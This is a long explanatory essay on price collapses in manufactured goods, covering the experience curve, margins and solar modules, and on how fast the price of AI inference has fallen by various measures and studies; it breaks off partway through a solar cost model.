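# Price collapses in manufactured goods and the price of AI inference

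## What sets the price of a manufactured good, and what a token is

In a price collapse, a good loses most of its price within years or decades. This happened to aluminium, synthetic indigo dye and computer memory, and later to solar modules and laboratory-grown diamonds. By most measures the price of running artificial intelligence (AI) models is now falling faster than any of these did. A price can fall this far because producers find a cheaper way to make the good, new producers enter, an industry builds more plant than its buyers need, a rare good stops being rare, or sellers settle for less profit on each unit. These causes often overlap but have different consequences for companies, so it helps to be exact about what a price contains.

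### Cost and margin

The price of a good is the cost of making it plus the margin the seller keeps. A price can therefore fall because the good became cheaper to make or because sellers accepted a smaller margin. Once sellers have given up their margin, any further lasting fall has to come from lower costs.

"Cost" is ambiguous, though. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 desk lamps a year. Each lamp uses $20 of metal, parts and electricity. Wages, rent and repairs cost $1 million a year however many lamps the factory makes. The owners also paid for the building, machines and design before they sold anything, and they need $2 million a year to recover that money with a normal return. These figures give three different costs for a lamp.

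- The **marginal cost** is the cost of one more lamp once the factory exists: $20.
- The **cash cost** is what the owners must pay to keep running, leaving out the plant they have already bought: $20 plus $10 of wages, rent and repairs, or $30.
- The **full cost** adds the plant, the research and the capital: $50.

Suppose the lamp sells for $60. The margin is $40 over marginal cost but only $10 over full cost, so one person can call the factory very profitable and another barely profitable. If the price drops to $40, the owners regret having built the factory, but they keep it open. Closing it wouldn't recover the money spent on the machines, and each lamp still brings in $10 more than its share of the cost of keeping the factory running. Below $30 the factory loses cash every week, and the owners will eventually close it.

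These figures also depend on how busy the factory is. If orders halve, the same wages and the same plant fall on half as many lamps:

| Cost per lamp | 100,000 lamps a year | 50,000 lamps a year |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | $20 | $20 |
| Cash cost | $30 | $40 |
| Full cost | $50 | $80 |

Marginal cost has not changed, but full cost has risen by more than half. An industry has overcapacity when its plants can make more than buyers want at a price that covers full cost. Its owners are then under pressure to fill their idle machines at almost any price above $20, even though they need a higher price than before to cover full cost.

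### The experience curve

Unit cost itself tends to fall as an industry makes more. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright plotted the cost of aeroplanes against the number built and found that each doubling of the total cut the cost by a steady percentage, which *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) puts at 20%. The pattern goes by the name of the experience curve, or Wright's law, and its usual form is

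C(Q) = C0 × (Q/Q0)^(−b)

Here Q is the total number of units ever made, C(Q) is the unit cost at that point, and C0 is the unit cost when the total was Q0. The exponent b sets how steeply the cost falls as Q grows. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so it cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) and most other work on the subject call the learning rate.

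At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32 and each doubling of total output cuts cost to 80% of its previous level. After ten doublings, cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting level, so a product that cost $100 now costs about $11. But ten doublings multiply total output by 1,024, and each one requires as many new units as all those made before it. If the industry had made 1,000 units at the start, the first doubling takes another 1,000 and the tenth takes another 512,000. Costs therefore fall fastest in young industries with fast-growing sales.

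The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, named the experience curve in 1966. It wanted to distinguish the curve from an older observation about labour alone, that hours per unit on repetitive work fall by some 10 to 15% with each doubling of accumulated output. According to Henderson's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, the main evidence came from semiconductors, many of which fell in price by about 25% in constant dollars each time the industry's accumulated output doubled. Henderson thought the effect was close to universal but admitted that nobody had adequately explained it.

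The experience curve describes the falling costs of many goods well, but it is much weaker evidence that making more units caused costs to fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested the curve on 51 products and technologies by repeatedly fitting it to a few years of past data and forecasting the years that followed. The forecasts did reasonably well, but so did forecasts that ignored output and assumed that cost falls by a constant percentage every year. The two methods are nearly equivalent for most products because total output grows at a fairly steady rate. Lafond and colleagues also acknowledge, but set aside, the problem that a lower price sells more units, so some of the link between output and cost may run from price to output.

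The curve also describes cost, but much of the evidence for it consists of prices, and sellers do not have to pass savings on. Henderson (1974), in *The Experience Curve Reviewed*, described two patterns. The prices of crushed limestone and integrated circuits followed cost down. The prices of gas ranges and the plastic PVC stayed nearly flat for years and then dropped steeply. During the flat years, the leading producer's margin widens and attracts competitors. The steep drop begins when an aggressive newcomer accepts a modest margin, when newcomers take all of the market's growth, or when a recession leaves plants idle. The collapse looks sudden, but much of it comes from cost savings that producers had made years before and kept.

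### Why identical goods lose their margin

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the standard argument for why competition pushes price down to marginal cost. Suppose a second factory opens and makes exactly the same lamp at the same cost, and both factories charge $60. The second owner cuts the price to $59, and every buyer switches to the second factory. The first owner responds by charging $58. Even at $21, a lamp brings in a dollar more than its marginal cost of $20, so the owners keep cutting until the price reaches $20.

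At $20, neither factory earns anything towards its fixed cost of $3 million a year for staff, rent and plant. This happens even though both owners acted sensibly at every step, and an investor who foresees it will not build the second factory.

In most real markets, price does not fall all the way to marginal cost. Bertrand assumed that either factory could supply every buyer alone. If neither can, some buyers have to use the more expensive seller, and prices stay higher. Buyers may also prefer one maker's lamp, and rivals who face each other for years may stop undercutting, with or without an illegal agreement. An owner who cannot cover cash cost will eventually close, which removes capacity and eases the pressure on the remaining sellers. Price still tends to be closer to marginal cost when the goods are more alike, there are more sellers and more plant stands idle. Sellers of goods with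 a large fixed cost and a small marginal cost are hurt most, because price can fall furthest below their average cost before anyone has a reason to stop cutting it.

### Tokens, and the several prices of AI

AI models fit that description well. A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers in training, by exposing the model to large amounts of text and other data. Inference is running the trained model to produce an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable available at a given time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Training corresponds to the lamp factory's machines and design, and the electricity and chip time for each additional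 answer correspond to the metal and parts.

Developers sell inference by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token of English is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 75 words. The count varies between models and languages, so a token is a less standard unit than a kilogram or a watt. Sellers charge different rates for different kinds:

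- **Input tokens** are the text that the user sends to the model.
- **Output tokens** are the text that the model generates. They include reasoning tokens, which many models produce while working towards an answer. Users do not see these as part of the answer but pay for them as output.
- **Cached input tokens** are input that the model has processed recently and can reuse, such as a long document about which someone asks several questions. Reuse saves most of the computing, and sellers charge much less for it.

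Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Output costs five times as much as uncached input, which costs forty times as much as cached input. Any single "price of a token" is therefore an average of the three prices, and it depends on the mix of tokens used.

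Caching alone can cut a bill substantially. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of an hour of coding with an older model, Claude Opus 5, at list prices (the prices a company posts) of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The session uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, for $0.625. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the token bill falls to $0.445, or 29% less, at the same list prices. This leaves out the charge for storing the text, which is 1.25 times the input price for a five-minute copy. Anthropic also takes half off for work that can wait and negotiates discounts with large customers, so the price paid is often lower than the list price.

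Two further prices matter for AI. The price per task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens a model uses to finish the task. A model with half the token price that needs three times as many tokens costs 50% more per task, so OpenAI warns its customers to compare models on the whole task. The quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed level of performance, whichever model supplies it. It falls when a developer releases a better model at the old model's price, even though no list price has changed.

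The price of a model also depends on who can sell it. Anthropic keeps the parameters of its Claude models private and decides who may offer them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so any company with suitable chips can host the model and sell access. Companies hosting the same model sell almost the same product, apart from speed and reliability, which is about as close as the AI market comes to several factories making an identical lamp. None of these hosts had to pay for the training.

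### One scale for price falls

Reports of price falls cover different spans and use different units, such as 90% over a decade or a halving every year. The annual log rate puts them on one scale. It is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price: divide the starting price by the final price, take the natural logarithm and divide by the number of years. (Strictly a fall has a minus sign, which it is simpler to drop when every price in question is falling.)

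*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), for example, estimates that the quality-adjusted list price per token fell at an annual log rate of 0.51 between January 2025 and July 2026. The fraction of a price that remains after a year is e (about 2.718) raised to minus the log rate. Here that is 0.60, a fall of about 40% a year. A 90% fall over ten years is a log rate of 0.23, or about 21% a year. A price that halves every year falls at a log rate of 0.69, and one that drops tenfold in a year falls at 2.3.

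Unlike percentages, log rates can be added across years. They can also be calculated from the experience curve. With a learning rate of 20% and cumulative output doubling every two years, unit cost falls at a log rate of 0.11, or about 11% a year. If a price falls much faster than this, cumulative output is growing faster, the learning rate is higher, or something other than experience is lowering the price, such as a shrinking margin.

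### Substitutes

A substitute is a good that buyers can use in place of another, as lab-grown diamonds can replace mined ones. When a substitute gets cheaper or better, buyers want less of the original. AI inference has two kinds of substitute, and the first is another model. Zhang and colleagues followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models by changing one line of text. A frontier model's share of revenue there halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies took four fifths of the share it lost. Price cuts explained almost none of the loss. The old models had not deteriorated, since weights do not wear out, but buyers had better models to choose from. OpenRouter's customers are the buyers most able to switch, and companies with negotiated contracts probably move more slowly. The speed also varied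 by use. Models lost half their share in nine weeks in programming but lost none in translation.

The second relation is with human work. *AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort, whereas AI can do part or all of some cognitive tasks, such as customer service, translation, document review and software development. In the model of *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), an organisation lowers its costs by moving a task from a person to an AI system once the system's risk-adjusted cost is lower than the person's. The price of tokens is therefore only part of the comparison, and cheaper tokens do not help much where a model does the job badly. Quality is also improving quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, against 17.9% for the version before it.

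Substitution can also lower the price of the human work that remains. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who find clients through online platforms. Most of them used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. Their clients have the same tools, and the interviews suggest that clients then base what they will pay on the shorter time the work takes with AI.

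## How fast the price of AI inference has fallen

Published estimates of the fall in AI prices range from about 7% a year to more than 99% a year, mostly because researchers measure different prices. Sellers rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale. A given level of performance gets cheaper quickly because newer models reach it for less money. The average price customers pay falls more slowly because many switch to better models. The cost of running the best available model has been rising.

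### Two points on a price list

The simplest calculation compares an old price list with a new one. In 2020 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3, an early language model. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares that with the $1 input price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest tier in OpenAI's July 2026 launch, and calculates a 60-fold fall, or about a halving every year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) also starts from GPT-3 but ends with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall in less than five years, or nearly fourfold a year. The two calculations differ only in the model used as the end point. Many other models could be used, and input prices in the second paper's data set range from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens.

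Recent prices at the top and bottom of OpenAI's range have also moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.5, the flagship in the spring of 2026, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. By October the top model was GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50 on the price list in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), so the flagship's input price had doubled within half a year. The cheapest tier lost about nine tenths of its price in three months. GPT-5.6 Luna launched in the summer at $1 and $6, and *TSFLab* (2026) lists its successor, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50 in October. A better estimate of the price trend needs many models and a clear rule for deciding which of them to compare.

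### The same model over time

One such rule is to follow each model's own price. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from old pricing pages in the Internet Archive, and averaged each model's input and output prices with weights of three to one. A matched-model index averages the change in log price across all models on sale in two consecutive months, then chains the monthly averages together. From January 2025 to July 2026, this index fell at a log rate of only 0.07 a year, or about 7%.

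Zhang and colleagues built a similar index from OpenRouter's listings between early 2024 and October 2026 and found a fall of 14% a year. Zhu's index falls at about the same rate if it starts in February 2024, so the two results are closer than they seem. But when Zhang and colleagues weighted each model by the tokens it sold, the index rose by about 11% a year. Two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had launched at promotional prices, and their developers raised the prices once customers had adopted them. Overall, sellers changed the list price in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a paid model was on sale.

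A matched-model index misses the main way AI gets cheaper, which is that companies release better models at old prices. A new model enters the index only in its second month, with its launch price as the baseline. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models to price software in the consumer price index. An official index of AI prices built the same way would show almost no fall.

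### The list price of a given quality

To measure the price of a fixed quality, Zhu first needed one number for the capability of each model. No single benchmark covers every model, so Zhu estimated capability from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing:

logit(s) = a × (θ − d) + error

Here s is a model's score on a benchmark as a proportion, and the logit, ln(s / (1 − s)), stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The number θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model with high scores on hard benchmarks gets a high θ. Zhu then fitted a second equation to the prices:

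ln(p) = α + β × θ + δ + error

In this equation, p is a model's posted price in a given month, β is the increase in log price for one more unit of capability, and δ is a separate effect for each month. Because the equation accounts for capability, the change in δ from month to month measures the change in price at constant quality. Economists call this a hedonic index and have long used such indexes for computers.

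The estimated fall of 0.51 a year in log price, adjusted for capability, combines two changes. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations over the eighteen months, a gain worth 0.58 a year at the going price of capability. The adjusted price therefore fell only because the models improved.

The fall also came in steps, when cheap and capable models arrived. Half of it happened in two months, February and September 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 accounts for about a third of the February step, and two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, account for most of the September one. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05 in total, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. This doesn't show that the decline has ended, because GPT-5.6 Luna launched in July, the last month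 of the period, and new models can enter Zhu's data a month late. GPT-6 Luna came later still.

An earlier version of Zhu's study covered prices through August 2026 and reported a faster rate of decline, 0.73 a year. The August prices came from live web pages, while those for all other months came from the archive. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median price did not change, so the apparent fall in August mostly reflected a different set of listings. Zhu now ends the period in July.

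Even for a fixed period, the rate ranges from 0.34 to 0.89, depending on how one treats the error in the estimate of θ and which benchmarks one trusts. The data cannot settle either choice. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions leak into the training data of later models, which makes those models score higher than they should. Ten benchmarks link the older and newer models in Zhu's scale. Zhu could test nine of them for a pattern that contamination would produce and found it in six, although other differences between older and newer models could also produce it.

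Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998), but it cut the estimated rate from 0.89 to 0.38 when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value. The rate fell because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Without the suspect benchmarks, the models on sale still gained about 1.5 standard deviations of capability, but each standard deviation corresponded to a price difference only half as large, so the same gain counted for half as much. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the rate dropped from 0.51 to 0.34, and its interval then included zero.

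Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable regression on OpenRouter's data and found a much faster fall of 71% a year, a log rate of 1.24. They weighted models by tokens sold, whereas Zhu weighted all models equally. Buyers tend to move to models that offer more capability per dollar, so weighting by use should speed up the measured fall. Zhu's own check of 56 models in 2025 supports this, since weighting by tokens raised the rate from 1.94 to 3.07. The two estimates also differ because Zhang and colleagues include 2024.

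### The cost of a fixed benchmark score

Other researchers use a score on one benchmark instead of a capability scale. They find the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date and measure how fast that cost falls. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, did this for the price per token between April 2023 and March 2025. In a talk to AI researchers, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) reported that the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The upper figure, which people still quote, describes the fastest case in an early period.

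In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how the cost of running a whole benchmark changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the tokens it used by the cheapest provider's price at the time. They regressed the log of that cost on the model's score and the date, so the coefficient on the date gives the rate at which cost fell for a given score. Their main results include only models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost, since a cost-conscious buyer would have no reason to choose the others.

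The cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, fell 5.3-fold a year. It fell 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The mathematics and science results are fairly solid. The software result is weak evidence that the cost fell, because it is based on 13 observations and its 90% interval runs from a slight rise to a 32-fold yearly fall.

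The most recent estimate is in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI by Emberson and Roodman (2026). They searched across models, reasoning settings (how long a model works before it answers) and token budgets for the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. On average the cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives annual falls of 7-fold to 10-fold for game puzzles and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics.

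The cost of achieving a given score falls more slowly as time passes. It drops by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, when the score first becomes achievable, and by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The 13-fold average therefore combines very fast falls for new capabilities with slower ones for old capabilities.

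Prices can also fall much less smoothly on a single benchmark than on average. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

### One exam, two models

One example in Roodman and Bye's summary compares two OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond. They estimate that o3, an early reasoning model, could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score in July 2026 for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall by their calculation.

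The yearly rate depends on the date used for o3. Roodman and Bye date it to 31 January 2025, which gives a fall of about 90-fold a year. Epoch AI's table of models dates o3 to 16 April 2025, and the January date probably belongs to the smaller o3-mini. Counting from April, the cost fell about 200-fold a year. Both rates are far above the 13-fold average, as one would expect from a vivid example, so neither is a good guide to the typical case.

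Cheaper tokens explain only part of the fall. Even GPT-3, in 2020, cost only 60 times as much per input token as Luna did at launch. The rest must come from Luna using far fewer tokens per question. At Luna's launch price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 pays for at most 67 output tokens, or about 50 words, with nothing left for input tokens, while $0.30 pays for 50,000. If Epoch used the launch prices, Luna must have answered PhD-level science questions with almost no written reasoning.

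A model could use fewer tokens because it is more capable and can answer at once what an older model had to work out at length, or because it saw the questions in training. The cost figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, which may both be partly true.

### What buyers paid

The prices so far are those of models that customers could buy. The average price they paid per token also depends on which models they chose. Zhang and colleagues calculated this average for OpenRouter, where customers pay the developer's list price plus a small fee, and found that it fell 17% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. Over the same period, the price of a fixed quality fell 71% a year. In logs, the annual declines are 0.19 and 1.24, so on these figures buyers took about 15% of the gain as cheaper tokens and the other 85% as better models.

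OpenRouter's data excludes consumer subscriptions and large companies with negotiated contracts. Nobody outside the companies knows how far contract prices are below list prices. Zhu points out that the prices buyers paid fell faster than list prices if discounts have grown since 2025, and more slowly if discounts have shrunk.

Caching can also make a customer's bill fall by more than the headline price. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Claude Opus 5 for both input and output, but the price of cached input fell by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. The bill for an AI agent that reads a million cached tokens, takes in 50,000 new ones and writes 10,000 during a long task would therefore fall by more than 20%.

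| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 cached input tokens | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| 50,000 new input tokens | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| 10,000 output tokens | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Total | $1.00 | $0.60 |

The bill falls by 40%, twice as much as the input and output prices. An index like Zhu's, which blends input and output and leaves out caching, would show only 20%. Long agent tasks reuse a lot of text, so for this kind of work the list-price indexes probably understate the fall. (The example leaves out the charge for storing text in the cache, which also fell by 20%.)

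### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the main estimates on the same scale.

| Price measured | Source | Period | Annual log rate | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price of the same model | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.07 | 7% |
| Average price paid on OpenRouter | Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | 0.19 | 17% |
| List price at fixed quality, all models equal | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.51 | 40% |
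| List price at fixed quality, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | 1.24 | 71% |
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.6 to 2.3 | 80% to 90% |
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score | Emberson and Roodman | since 2023 | 2.6 | 92% |
| Price per token at a fixed benchmark score | Cottier and colleagues | April 2023 to March 2025 | 2.2 to 6.8 | 89% to 99.9% |

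The lower three rows follow the cheapest model that reaches a score, and the hedonic rows follow the whole market. Following only the cheapest model makes the measured fall faster. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the yearly fall slowed from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond, and from 4.7-fold to 1.6-fold on the software benchmark. The cheapest model that passes one test may also be a poor replacement for the model it undercuts. GPT-5.6 Luna launched at a fifth of the token price of GPT-5.5 and beat it on 9 of 23 benchmarks. But on a test of recalling details from long texts it scored only 41.3%, against 81.5% for GPT-5.5, so a buyer who needs long documents read accurately did not get the same quality for 80% less.

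This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model. The lowest price per token fell at a log rate of 0.46 a year among models above the January 2025 median of capability, and 0.84 among those above the 75th percentile. Both rates are well below Emberson and Roodman's 2.6. Zhu's period is shorter and includes the flat months of 2026, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Much of the rest likely comes from the number of tokens used, which price per token doesn't measure.

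Token use has raised some estimates of the rate of decline and lowered others. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite this, their later starting date and their much larger sample of models as reasons why their rate is lower than Cottier's. Emberson and Roodman also count tokens, but they let the buyer choose the cheapest reasoning setting that still reaches the score. As models improve, a setting that uses fewer tokens can reach it, so the cost falls faster than the token price, as it did for Luna.

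No one has yet measured the change in price per task well for a broad set of tasks. Zhu tried to build a quality-adjusted index and got three series that disagree on the direction. Two rise, at log rates of 0.31 and 0.79 a year, and the third falls at 0.48, but all three intervals include zero. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, so the series could not show a model using fewer tokens over time. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest routes. They therefore neither support nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

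Contamination is a bigger risk for the cost of a fixed score than for a hedonic index. Zhu's index averages over many models and benchmarks, and its estimated rate of price decline still shrank by between a third and 57%, depending on the method, when Zhu removed the suspect benchmarks. A fixed-score series depends on one cheap model passing one test. If that model was trained on the test questions, the series drops and stays down, because it records the lowest cost so far. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on old questions, so contamination makes prices appear to fall faster than they did.

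Benchmarks also leave out much of the cost of real work. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article argued that this cost includes retries, checks and a person who signs off on the result, and expected the total to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. That seems right for any job where human checking is a large part of the cost. If checking takes half of the original budget and does not get cheaper, the total cannot fall by more than half, however cheap tokens become.

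The best estimate depends on what it is for. For a developer who wants a known, fixed task done as cheaply as possible and can switch models freely, the most relevant estimate is a 5-fold to 13-fold fall a year, and the lower end is safer for tasks that models could already do two years ago. For someone who wants to know how the general price level of AI has moved, the fall in quality-adjusted list prices is a better measure, at between 0.34 and 1.24 a year in logs. A finance department predicting its average price per token should expect a much slower fall, because its staff will probably keep moving to better models.

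### The newest models cost more to run

The cost of the best available performance rose while each fixed level of performance got cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running each of three benchmarks on the model that held the record at each date. That cost rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even though the price per token generally fell. The records come from only five to seven models per benchmark, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the cost rose on all three.

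Both trends can hold at once because the last few points of performance take a lot of extra computing. If the price of inference falls tenfold while the next improvement in the score needs 100 times as much inference, the record run costs ten times as much as before. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

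Higher spending also accounts for some of the apparent progress in AI. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast at a constant cost as they did overall. The effect was much smaller on the mathematics and software benchmarks, where record scores improved 14% and 12% faster than scores at a constant cost. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, may have improved mathematics and coding without making each answer longer.

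The rising cost of record runs makes testing expensive. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models costs thousands of dollars, which strains small academic groups. According to Cottier, thoroughly testing the newest models' abilities costs millions of dollars a year, but those abilities soon become cheap enough for many people to use. Evaluators who wait for the price to fall will therefore learn about a dangerous ability at about the time it spreads.

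### Faster than batteries, computing and DNA sequencing

Roodman and Bye find that AI's 13-fold yearly fall in price is four times faster than the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries, and 54 times faster than that of electricity in the century up to 1973.

The figure of 18 that Roodman and Bye report is a ratio of log rates, which means that AI needs one eighteenth of the time that batteries needed for the same proportional fall. The cost of a fixed AI score halves in a little over three months, and the cost of batteries halved in about five years. TechSpot reports that batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, which is a fall of 13% a year, or a log rate of 0.14. AI's log rate is 2.56, about 18 times as large. Other measures give smaller ratios, since AI's yearly percentage fall,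 92%, is only seven times that of batteries, and its yearly factor, 13, is about 11 times the 1.15 for batteries. The computing figure also fits a ratio of log rates, because a fall of hundreds of billions of times over about 60 years is a log rate of a little over 0.4, or about a sixth of AI's.

The same definition gives the yearly fall that each ratio implies. The last two columns repeat the comparison with other measures of AI's price.

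| Technology | Implied log rate | Implied fall per year | AI's speed at 13-fold a year | AI's speed for a two-year-old score (4.7-fold) | AI's speed by Zhu's index (0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.64 | 47% | 4 times | 2.4 times | 0.8 times |
| Computing | 0.43 | 35% | 6 times | 3.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Lithium batteries | 0.14 | 13% | 18 times | 11 times | 3.6 times |
| Electricity | 0.05 | 5% | 54 times | 33 times | 11 times |

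On all three measures, the price of AI inference has fallen much faster than the prices of batteries and electricity. By Zhu's central estimate, though, it has fallen only slightly faster than the price of computing and more slowly than the price of DNA sequencing.

A fixed benchmark score is still a reasonable choice, because it is the closest thing AI has to a unit like the kilowatt-hour of battery storage, which was the same product in 1991 and 2024. The mismatch between periods is a more serious problem. Epoch's direct data on AI start in 2023, and rougher estimates go back to 2021. The computing series stops in 2001 and the electricity series covers a hundred years, so both average over decades of faster and slower decline. AI's rate comes from the first few years of a new industry, when costs usually fall fastest. Comparing it with the fastest few years of each older technology would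 be fairer, and the ratios would almost certainly be smaller.

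## Falling production costs and overcapacity: solar modules

The price of solar modules has fallen by more than 99% since the 1970s, and the record is detailed enough to separate the effect of lower production costs from that of thinner margins. A module is a finished solar panel, priced per watt of power it generates in standard bright sunlight. Chemical plants purify silicon into polysilicon, wafer makers melt it into ingots and slice these into thin wafers, cell makers turn the wafers into solar cells, and module makers wire the cells together under glass. A more efficient module generates more watts, so the price per watt already adjusts for quality. It is therefore best compared with the quality-adjusted price of AI inference.

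### Fifty years of lower prices

Solar modules cost $115 per watt in 1975, $32 in 1980, $5.66 in 2000 and $0.26 in 2022, in 2021 dollars, according to Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023). The price fell 450-fold over that period. The underlying series, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), combines three older data sets, excludes installation costs and uses European benchmark prices from 2010 onwards.

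Module prices stayed a little above $4 between 2004 and 2008, while the world's total solar capacity grew almost fivefold. Solar manufacturers had long used wafers rejected by the computer chip industry, but around 2006 their demand for silicon overtook that of the chip makers. The price of polysilicon then surged until its producers had built new plants, as *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) explains. Module prices fell 77% from 2008 to 2012.

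Some of that drop came from the end of the silicon shortage, and some of the rest came from a price war. *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Chinese companies borrowed heavily in 2009 and 2010 to build factories to supply European and American buyers. When the euro crisis came in 2011, governments cut their solar subsidies and demand dropped. Hundreds of Chinese solar firms stopped operating, and two of the largest, Suntech and LDK, collapsed in 2013.

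### The learning rate depends on the years

Our World in Data puts the learning rate for solar modules at 20% per doubling of total installed capacity. The ITRPV (2026), an annual roadmap that 38 companies and research institutes compile, finds 26% for 1976 to 2025. The difference compounds, so after ten doublings the price would be 11% of its original level at a 20% rate and 5% at a 26% rate.

The choice of years matters even more. TaiyangNews' *Solar PV Industry Sets 703 GW Shipment Record in 2024* reports that the previous edition of the roadmap gave a learning rate of 25.8% for 1976 to 2024 but 40.7% for 2006 to 2024 alone. The shorter period starts during the silicon shortage, when prices were high relative to costs, and ends in a price war, when they were below costs. Much of that 40.7% probably comes from falling margins. The same effect, on a smaller scale, probably raised the estimate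 for the full series from 24.9% to 26% over the last three editions as the price-war years entered the data, so the increase is not good evidence that producers began to learn faster.

Even a perfect record of costs would not show why they fell. Total output, plant size, research spending and workers' experience all grew over the same decades, so a curve that relates cost only to output also includes the effects of the other three. A government that subsidises solar power wants to know whether buying more modules makes them cheaper, or whether research would have made them cheaper anyway.

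### What made modules cheaper to produce

Kavlak and colleagues tried to answer this by modelling the cost of a module from its physical parts. They estimate that a typical module cost $29.07 a watt to make in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. These are production costs, so changes in margin do not affect them. Their equation for the cost per watt is

C = α / (σ × A × η × y) × [A × v × ρ × p + c × A + p0 × (K / K0)^(−b)]

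The brackets contain three kinds of cost for each wafer:

- Silicon costs depend on the wafer's area A, the silicon used per unit of area v (including waste), the density of silicon ρ and the price of polysilicon p.
- Other materials, such as glass and metal pastes, cost c per unit of area.
- Electricity, labour, maintenance and depreciation cost p0 in a plant of standard size K0, and less in a plant whose output K is larger. The exponent b is 0.27, so a plant ten times as large cuts these costs by 46%.

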